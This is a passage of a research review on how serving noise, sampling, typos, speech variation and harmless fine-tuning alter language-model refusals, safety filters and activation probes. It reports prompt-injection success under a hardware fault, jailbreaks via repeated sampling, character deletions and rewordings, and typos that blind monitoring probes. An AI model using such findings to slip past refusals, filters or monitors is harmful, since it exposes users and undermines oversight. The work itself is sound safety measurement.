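|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The rise for Qwen3.6-27B could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with about 90 faulty runs per model, and with so few runs a nine-point rise is less than two standard deviations from zero, even if the normal rate is known exactly. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from an agent's ordinary variation.

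AgentDojo also includes prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. To exclude agents that had broken down, the researchers compared only runs in which the agent still completed the user's task. Random faults changed the injections' success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points in each of the three models.

One fault had a much larger effect. Rubey and colleagues took a random fault that had caused a prompt injection to succeed and ran Qwen3.6-27B with that fault on the whole test. The success rate of hostile instructions rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the part of the test that involves the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58% of users' tasks with the fault and 56% without it.

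Here a random hardware fault clearly weakened a safety-related behaviour and left general ability intact. But the researchers selected the fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. Resisting hidden instructions is also a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request.

Researchers who average results over many random faults could easily miss cases like this one. If one fault in 1,000 weakened refusals this strongly, they would need about 3,000 independently damaged copies of a model for a 95% chance of including at least one such fault. They would also need to send each copy enough harmful requests to notice the change.

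## Batching and rounding differences during serving

Rounding differences arise on any busy server, even when all the hardware works correctly. A user can send the same request to the same model twice and get two different answers, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The answers differ because the processor added the same numbers in a different order, which changed how the results were rounded.

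### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078, and anything in between has to round to one or the other. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

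Adding the two small numbers together first gives a sum just large enough to raise the total to 1.0078. Adding them to the total one at a time leaves it unchanged, because each is rounded away. 32-bit numbers have much finer steps, so both orders give the same result.

The order in which a model adds up the products in each layer depends on the kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the processor. When a server processes many requests at once, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to compute. With few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. Servers batch whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size rises and falls with traffic (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, *LLM-42*, 2026).

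*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that rounding differences during serving come mainly from changes in batch size, which users can neither see nor control. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish. But multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time, and the result changed only when the batch size changed.

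### From a rounding difference to a different token

Bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Suppose a borderline harmful request reaches an idle server, and the token that opens a refusal scores 12.0625 while the token that opens a compliant answer scores 12. On a busy server, a different order of addition might lower the first score by 0.0625 and raise the second by the same amount. The answer would then open with the compliant token, and the rest may follow from it. If the scores had been 12 and 9, the same change would have made no difference.

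Yuan and colleagues recorded a near-tie of this kind, though not in a refusal. In one run, a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a score gap of about 0.125, or two steps. In another run, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much batching changes the gap between the two highest scores. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 positions.

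| Number format | Standard deviation of the change in the gap | Top choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 320 |

About half of the changes in the two 16-bit formats were exactly zero, and 99.9% of the bfloat16 changes were no larger than 0.375. A refusal margin of 2 is more than five times as large. In another float16 run, all 62 changed choices came from the 4.3% of positions where the gap was below 0.05. Batching is therefore a much weaker disturbance than the noise in most laboratory experiments, and it can change only decisions that were almost tied.

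However, near-ties are common enough in ordinary text to matter. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a rate of 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. If each token changed independently at that rate, a 200-token answer would have about a 60% chance of changing somewhere. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar rate for single tokens, with the model's top choice changing on 1.0% of prompts when they were run in a batch of 50 instead of alone.

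Most of these changes are harmless. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The wording of a refusal can change in the same way while the model still refuses, so the share of answers that change is little evidence about safety until someone labels the answers.

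### Refusals compared with quiz answers

Kadadekar did this labelling in four linked studies, all at temperature zero. The first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak-style prompts and questions that test for social bias. The capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Each of the 31,410 rows of data held one prompt's results under the conditions being compared.

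Safety labels changed in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%. In a smaller repeat with prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Most of the difference in the original run may have come from the scoring, because Kadadekar's manual check confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent changes. That implies a corrected safety rate of about 0.16%, close to the original capability rate. An automatic scorer can easily misread a reworded refusal but is unlikely to misread a multiple-choice letter.

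Only one person did the manual review, so how often a second reviewer would have agreed is unknown. The overall direction of the changes is also uncertain, because an automated re-scoring left 26 changes towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones, a split that chance could easily produce.

Kadadekar's second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the difference between safety and capability disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Of the changes with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Batching therefore made these models refuse more often overall, though the direction depends partly on how often a model complied to begin with. Kadadekar scored this study by matching text patterns, without manual review, so some of the 240 changes are probably rewordings too.

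The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero in the most stable model to 2.39% in the least stable. Kadadekar sorted the models into four groups by type of safety training, and the groups' average rates differed by only 0.28 percentage points (p = 0.942). With 15 models, the test could have missed a modest effect.

Output instability, the share of a model's answers whose text changed at all under batching, was a much better predictor of the rate of changed safety labels, with a correlation of 0.909 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't change unless the text does. The measure is still useful, since a developer can count changed texts without using a judge or sending harmful requests.

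These rates may not carry over to other services. Kadadekar ran the models in float16, and in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test bfloat16 produced about seven times as many changed tokens. The rates may also differ for models that reason at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested one such model on a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. If a reasoning model generates thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, a rounding difference that flips a near-tie between early tokens could change which it does.

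### Whether other users' requests matter

Kadadekar's third study tested whether the other requests in a batch affect safety. It used vLLM, which adds new requests to a running batch as others finish, and compared five mixtures of neighbouring requests across 14,250 records. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only shifts of at least 4.7 percentage points, nearly 30 times the corrected rate from the first study. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

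Only 31 labels changed, and 28 of them moved towards unsafe answers. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way. But Kadadekar pooled three conditions, and if the same few prompts changed in each, there are far fewer than 31 independent observations. In the second study, changes towards safe answers outnumbered changes towards unsafe ones by two to one.

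The content of other requests in a batch probably doesn't affect a request's output, because each request has its own row in the calculation and ordinary kernels don't mix rows. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this on text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. When they swapped the other texts in a batch but kept its dimensions the same, the results were identical to the last bit. The number and length of the other requests can still affect the output, because they change the batch's dimensions and therefore the order of addition.

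Some quantized models are an exception because they round activations to 8-bit integers and choose the spacing of the levels from the largest values in the whole batch. One text that produces unusually large values can then widen the spacing for the whole batch. Kasa and colleagues found that this changed up to about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier, at a batch size of 256. Setting the spacing in advance removed the effect.

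### Kernels that keep one order

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers in each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. For the attention step, in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, Thinking Machines split each sum into pieces of a fixed size and let the number of pieces vary. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Kadadekar's fourth study reran 55 rows whose safety labels had changed in the first study, using vLLM's standard kernels and then its batch-invariant ones. With the standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, while none changed with the batch-invariant kernels.

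Kadadekar changed only the order of addition between the two runs, which is strong evidence that it caused those 22 changes. The test can't show how often such changes happen, because Kadadekar chose the rows because they had changed before. It also covered only three small models on one version of vLLM and one type of processor.

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) ran a similar comparison on a 31-billion-parameter model. It read regulatory documents and labelled each requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Eight senders submitted 70 prompts at the same time, five times each. With batch invariance off, the text varied for 58 prompts and the label for five, but neither varied when it was on.

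Suzuki's rate of five in 70, about 7%, is far above Kadadekar's corrected rate. Suzuki's prompts were long, the judgments were often difficult, and each prompt had five chances to vary. Refusal decisions could also vary more often if a service received many borderline requests.

Batch invariance slows a server down, though estimates of the cost vary widely:

- Suzuki's test took 18% longer.
- Thinking Machines' early version took 42 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26.
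- Gond and colleagues found that total output fell by 56% when one request out of 11 needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

Other methods use less computation by checking only some tokens. Chu and colleagues recompute a token with a fixed order of addition only when the top two candidates have close scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing 18.56% of tokens was enough to make every answer in their tests reproducible. Developers are also adopting batch invariance. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (jianyuh, 2026) describes the batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek built for its V4 model.

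A fixed order of addition makes a model's answers reproducible, but not necessarily safe. A model that complies with a borderline request under that order will comply every time. The benefit is that a safety test run on one request at a time gives the same results as when the service is busy, as long as the hardware and software also match. Suzuki found that outputs still changed with the type of processor and the server's scheduling settings.

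A system without batch invariance can also appear perfectly stable in a test by luck. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens at batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions, while batches of 32 changed it at none.

Changing the serving program can have much larger effects than changing the batch size. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the model, settings and hardware the same and found that changing the program shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. Besides rounding, programs differ in how they format prompts and process token scores, which also contributes to these shifts. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five programs and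 found larger differences on factual questions than on tests of social bias. Neither this result nor Kadadekar's 15-model study suggests that safety-related behaviour is especially sensitive to serving conditions, though bias tests don't measure refusals.

### Filters and monitors

Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers and changed one serving condition at a time. The classifiers sort texts by sentiment, emotion or topic, but services also use text classifiers as safety filters. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 226,104 labels. In bfloat16, the same change moved the probabilities of one prediction by 56.7 percentage points, although label changes were concentrated among texts where the top two classes were close.

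A classifier's label provably can't change if the gap between its two most probable classes is more than twice the total probability that moves between classes. For example, if a filter rates a text 70% harmful and 30% harmless, the gap is 40 percentage points, so the label holds as long as fewer than 20 points move.

That guarantee offers less protection for safety filters, because many of them act on a probability threshold instead of the most probable label. If a filter blocks texts that it rates at least 90% likely to be harmful, a fall from 92% to 88% lets the text through, even though "harmful" is still the most probable label.

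The largest effect came from padding rather than rounding. Servers often add blank tokens to shorter texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. In classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, the blanks came first and changed the input by shifting the position number of every real token. Changing the amount of padding altered about one in five of the labels these classifiers assigned. It altered none in classifiers based on BERT, where the blanks come last, or in a newer Qwen3 model that represents positions by the distance between tokens. Filters built on recent language models should therefore be less sensitive to padding, since those models mostly use relative positions.

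Kasa and colleagues did not test a safety filter, so their rates can't be applied to one directly, but the mechanisms are general and affect how much protection a filter adds. If a model wrongly answered 0.1% of harmful requests and a filter independently missed 1% of those answers, one harmful request in 100,000 would get through. But a request that is borderline for the model may well be borderline for the filter too, in which case multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure.

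Some services also monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that read its activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes to detect spam and sentiment in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then varied the batch size and number format. When the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed.

The verdicts were much less stable once the models began generating text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs had different tokens. The probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text differed, compared with at most 0.15% where it matched. The verdict of a probe that reads the answer can therefore change when a request is repeated, mainly because the generated text is different.

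## Random sampling and accidental changes to the prompt

Rounding differences can change an answer only where two tokens have nearly equal scores. Most chat services deliberately add much more randomness by drawing each token at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Users add still more by making typing errors and wording the same question differently.

### Temperature and seeds

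Before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, the software divides every score by the temperature T. If only two opening tokens are possible and the refusal margin is m, the model opens with compliance with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m/T)).

| Margin m | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 5.4% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 33% | 38% |

Sampling at temperature T has the same effect as adding random noise proportional to T to each score and picking the highest. At T = 1, the noise in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8. That is more than 20 times the 0.084 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured for batching in bfloat16.

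The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and the same scores always give the same answer, while a new seed may give a different one. At temperature zero the seed should have no effect.

A single answer is a poor measure of how often a prompt fails because, as Broadwater points out, the measured rate can only be 0% or 100%. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testing many requests once each can still give a good estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show whether a few requests fail often or many fail rarely.

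### How often a decision changes

Larsen sent 876 plainly worded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

The label changed at least once for 18% of requests in Gemma 3 and for 26% to 28% in the other three models. Many of these changes were between refusing and giving partial help with warnings. Counting only changes into or out of full compliance lowers the average across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

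Higher temperatures made decisions less stable. Across the five seeds, labels changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 came partly from rounding differences and partly from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the answers inconsistently for nine of those requests. At that error rate, the judge alone would account for about 51 of the 81 requests whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

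Sampling made individual decisions less predictable, but it didn't make the models more harmful on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the models wrote less coherent answers.

Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The overall share of changed decisions is therefore a poor guide to how often decisions change for the most dangerous requests.

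Larsen recommends one test answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. These numbers are enough to find a model's most common response to nearly every request, but detecting rare failures takes many more answers. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, three answers have a 14% chance of including a harmful one, and ten have a 40% chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers at every temperature tested and warns against relying on three or fewer answers per prompt.

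### The arithmetic of repetition

If each answer to a request has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, that chance is 22% after 25 tries and 63% after 100. It is reasonable to assume independence when the same model answers the same request with fresh seeds. The calculation is wrong when p is an average over requests that differ in risk. In each row below, 100 requests have an average risk of 1% per answer.

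| How the risk is spread | Requests expected to fail at least once in 25 tries |
|---|---|
| All 100 requests have a 1% risk | 22 |
| Ten have a 10% risk, the others none | 9 |
| One always fails, the others never do | 1 |

Using the average in the formula overstates how many requests will eventually fail and understates the chance that a risky request will fail if someone keeps repeating it. In the second row, each of the ten risky requests has a 93% chance of failing within 25 tries.

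In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 plain harmful requests and found that the risk varies widely.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully at temperature 0, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
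| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B never failed on 26% of the requests, even with 10,000 tries at each. If every request had carried a 1.6% risk per try, it would almost certainly have failed on all of them.

Judge errors also add up over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests that each got 10,000 safe answers. The low figure for Olmo suggests that Angell and colleagues' judge made fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests and found a success rate of 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

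Measuring very small risks by ordinary sampling would take millions of answers. Angell and colleagues instead steer the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the steering:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and steered models write that answer. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the steered model to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

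To test harmless changes of wording with this method, the researchers had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The estimated risk could shift by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about one in eight million, but when it was reworded to ask for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the risk was 28%. This was the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, so a typical one would change the risk less, and 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check an estimate as small as one in eight million. Still, testing only one wording per request could give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from other wordings.

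### One random change and the worst of 25

In an early study, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues measured how random character changes affect refusals in 17 models. They changed 5% of the characters in each of 450 harmful requests by replacing, inserting or deleting characters at random. They made 25 versions of each request for each type of change, and the models answered at temperature 0.

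Deleting characters raised the success rate from 14.0% to 25.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.9% to 44.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A request counted as a success if the judge flagged at least two of its 25 answers. Vega and colleagues chose this rule after checking 1,220 sets of answers by hand, because a single flag was too often a mistake.

These figures apply to somebody who tries 25 versions of a request, whereas a person who mistypes a request usually sends one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged at least one of the 25 deletion versions for 33.1% of requests. A single random version would therefore succeed between 1.3% of the time, if the judge flagged only one version of each of those requests, and 33.1%, if it flagged all of them. The 14.0% rate for unaltered prompts lies within this range, so the result doesn't show that an average typing error makes a model less safe.

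Resending the unaltered prompt 25 times at temperature 1 worked about as well for three of the four models below. In both 25-try columns, success means that at least one of the 25 answers was flagged.

| Model | One try, unaltered, temperature 0 | 25 tries, unaltered, temperature 1 | 25 tries, random deletions, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 44.9% | 47.8% |
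| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 77.3% | 76.0% |

Much of the effect therefore seems to come from making 25 attempts rather than from the misspellings themselves. Phi 3 Small is an exception, since deletions broke noticeably more of its refusals than resending did.

### Typing errors in newer models

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested more realistic typing errors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. One version of each message had three or four errors, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. Another version had an error in every second word.

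In 27 of 294 pairs of clean and mistyped malicious messages, the model switched between refusing and complying. The switch was towards compliance 15 times and towards refusal 12 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the switches towards compliance came from the more heavily mistyped version. In one example, Llama refused to help somebody break into the Pentagon. When half the words were misspelled, it still refused, but then described the building's security measures in general terms.

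A typing error disturbs the activations strongly but briefly. Typing errors rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, more than the 27 to 37 degrees from the milder random vectors in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. But those vectors acted on nearly every token, while the effect of a typing error fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. This probably helps explain why a few typing errors rarely change a refusal.

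Typos did more damage to a monitor. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious messages from the activation at the end of the user's turn. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages without typos but only 85.4% of those with a few. Some of the typos were near the end of the message, close to where the probe was applied. A service that relies on such a probe could become less safe even if the model itself still refuses harmful requests.

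### Voices, background sound and transcription

Spoken requests bring other accidental changes. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to eight versions of speech models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio. One set of recordings had clean, neutral speech. The other varied the speaker's accent, age and emotion, with music or public noise behind 30% of the recordings.

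In English, the varied recordings changed each model's refusal rate by no more than 0.7 percentage points. In Chinese, all eight refusal rates fell, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. The largest fall was in Gemini 3 Flash, from 88.1% to 84.7%. The consistent direction suggests a small real effect in Chinese, but all the models received the same recordings, so their results aren't independent.

Wang and colleagues discarded any recording for which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. Error rates are often higher in real use. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of speech recognition for financial voice assistants, measured average word error rates of 6.0% for clean audio, 12.9% over a telephone line and 28.6% with several kinds of interference combined. The refusal results therefore apply to clearly intelligible speech and may not hold on a bad line. They may also not hold for assistants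 that transcribe speech before passing it to a text model, since a transcription error can replace a word with another real word and change the meaning of the request.

### Whether outputs should be fixed

Researchers disagree about whether a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Thinking Machines treats unwanted variation as a bug that engineers can fix, and its batch-invariant kernels make tests repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed outputs are the wrong goal for probabilistic systems. Joshi and colleagues prefer that the range, frequencies and meaning of the answers stay stable, even if the wording varies. They accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

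Their main safety objection to repeatable computation is that one fixed answer per prompt hides rare dangerous answers, which appear only when researchers sample many times and vary the prompt. The results from Angell and colleagues support this concern, but repeatable computation doesn't limit researchers to one answer per prompt. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition and still let researchers choose the temperature. A researcher can sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 recorded seeds, and another can reproduce all of them on a matching system.

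Joshi and colleagues also object that a harmful prompt, once somebody has found it, works every time on a deterministic model. They are right, but sampling offers little protection, because a prompt that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

Developers still have to choose a temperature for the finished service. Larsen recommends 0 for safety-critical uses because decisions are most stable there. Vega and colleagues suggest that commercial services might reduce the risk from random character changes by not offering temperature 0, but their figures give little support for that advice. With 25 random deletions, the success rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 47.8% at temperature 0 to 58.2% at temperature 1.

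Temperature 0 removes most of the benefit of resending an identical prompt, but people still word and type their requests differently. A safety test at temperature 0 therefore needs several wordings of each request. Tests of a service that samples its answers also need to repeat each wording.

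## Fine-tuning and steering with harmless aims

Many developers adapt a general chat model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that work. In early 2024, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI listed six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that let customers fine-tune their models or planned to. Other developers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its style or format. Either change can weaken refusals more than most random disturbances do, even when the developer doesn't intend it.

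### Harmless training data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first prominent report of this. The researchers fine-tuned models for one pass through public collections of instructions with helpful answers: Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, which also includes images. They then sent each model 330 plainly worded harmful requests at temperature 0 and counted the answers that GPT-4, as judge, gave the worst score, five out of five.

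| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety tuning, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. After fine-tuning, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

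Larger updates and smaller batches of examples during training also generally made the loss of safety worse. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is often caused by poor training settings rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. Better settings brought the share of unsafe answers in their tests below the original 16%.

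### A hundred ordinary examples

A model can lose most of its refusals after very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization to train a Llama 3.1 model until it gave no harmful answers to the requests in HEx-PHI, a collection built by Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised its harmful compliance rate to 67.0%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 raised it to 67.9%.

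They ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as Meta and Alibaba released them, with no extra safety tuning. The table compares full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

| Fine-tuning | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful compliance | Qwen: MMLU |
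|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the preference-tuned model suffered similar damage, its nearly flat rate between 100 and 5,000 examples masks a large decline in general ability.

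Other results are better evidence that refusals are especially fragile. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU, while its harmful compliance rose by 56 points. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama lost about 3 points on MMLU, and its harmful compliance rose by 39 points.

MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so a fairer comparison is with something the model learned as recently as its refusals. Guo and colleagues trained both models on a test of knowledge about news articles and then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples. Qwen's score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 in the first step and fell only to 37.9 in the second, so it kept most of its gain. Llama's rose from 44.6 to 46.2 and then fell to 39.8, below where it started. Only the Qwen result supports the idea that new refusals are more fragile than other new learning.

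### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues explain the collapse by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. If Δ is the list of changes, the model's answers to harmful requests move away from the safety-tuned original by approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher matrix, plays the role that the Hessian plays in the theory of weight noise. A direction with sensitivity λ contributes λa²/2 when the weights move a distance a along it.

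Refusals depended on fewer directions than answers to science questions. Among the 64 strongest directions in each part of the model, the strongest accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Safety tuning reduced the strongest sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose again in the last few layers. In the final layer it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

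The first of these changes, in which safety tuning made the model flatter, fits poorly with the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that safety tuning ends at a sharp solution. But Guo and colleagues estimated F from the slope of the log-probability of a refusal, which tends to be small when the model is already likely to refuse and large when it isn't. Some of the flattening and re-sharpening could therefore be an effect of changes in how often the model refuses, not a cause. This can't explain all of it, because sensitivity in the middle layers kept falling even as refusals disappeared.

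They also computed a refusal margin at every layer by converting that layer's activations into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for complying rose earlier and ended higher.

Finally, they copied activations from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin, but nearly any difference between two models would appear at that layer, because only a rescaling and a conversion into token scores come after it. Copying activations in earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens late.

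### Erased or bypassed

Guo and colleagues conclude from these results that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harm but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. Their recovery experiments fit this conclusion, since 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000.

Refusals also came back without further training when the researchers started each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had received 10,000 safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received 256.

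The opening-phrase result is weak evidence that safety tuning survives, because the untuned version of Llama 2 responds to such phrases in much the same way. The ten-example result is stronger, but nobody gave the same ten examples to a control model that had never had safety tuning. The researchers checked the repaired models with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which wouldn't reveal whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

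Still, "bypassed" seems the better description. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar view from different measurements, reporting that the loss on harmful content kept its overall shape across the weights after every fine-tuning method it tested. The paper infers that safety behaviour had shifted to less influential regions. The distinction matters mainly for repair, since a user who asks for something dangerous gets the same answer either way.

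### Models tuned by companies

The researchers did the safety tuning for the preference-tuned model in the headline result themselves, perhaps less thoroughly than a company would. The results in the table above mostly remove that concern for small open models, because the safety tuning in the versions that Meta and Alibaba released collapsed too. Fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples had much the same effect, raising harmful compliance to 66.9% in Llama and 73.6% in Qwen.

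The size of the collapse depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples refused 90.5% of requests before harmless fine-tuning and 47.0% afterwards. Meta's original model refused 44.8%. By that measure, harmless fine-tuning removed nearly all the effect of the extra safety examples but left that of Meta's own safety tuning about the same.

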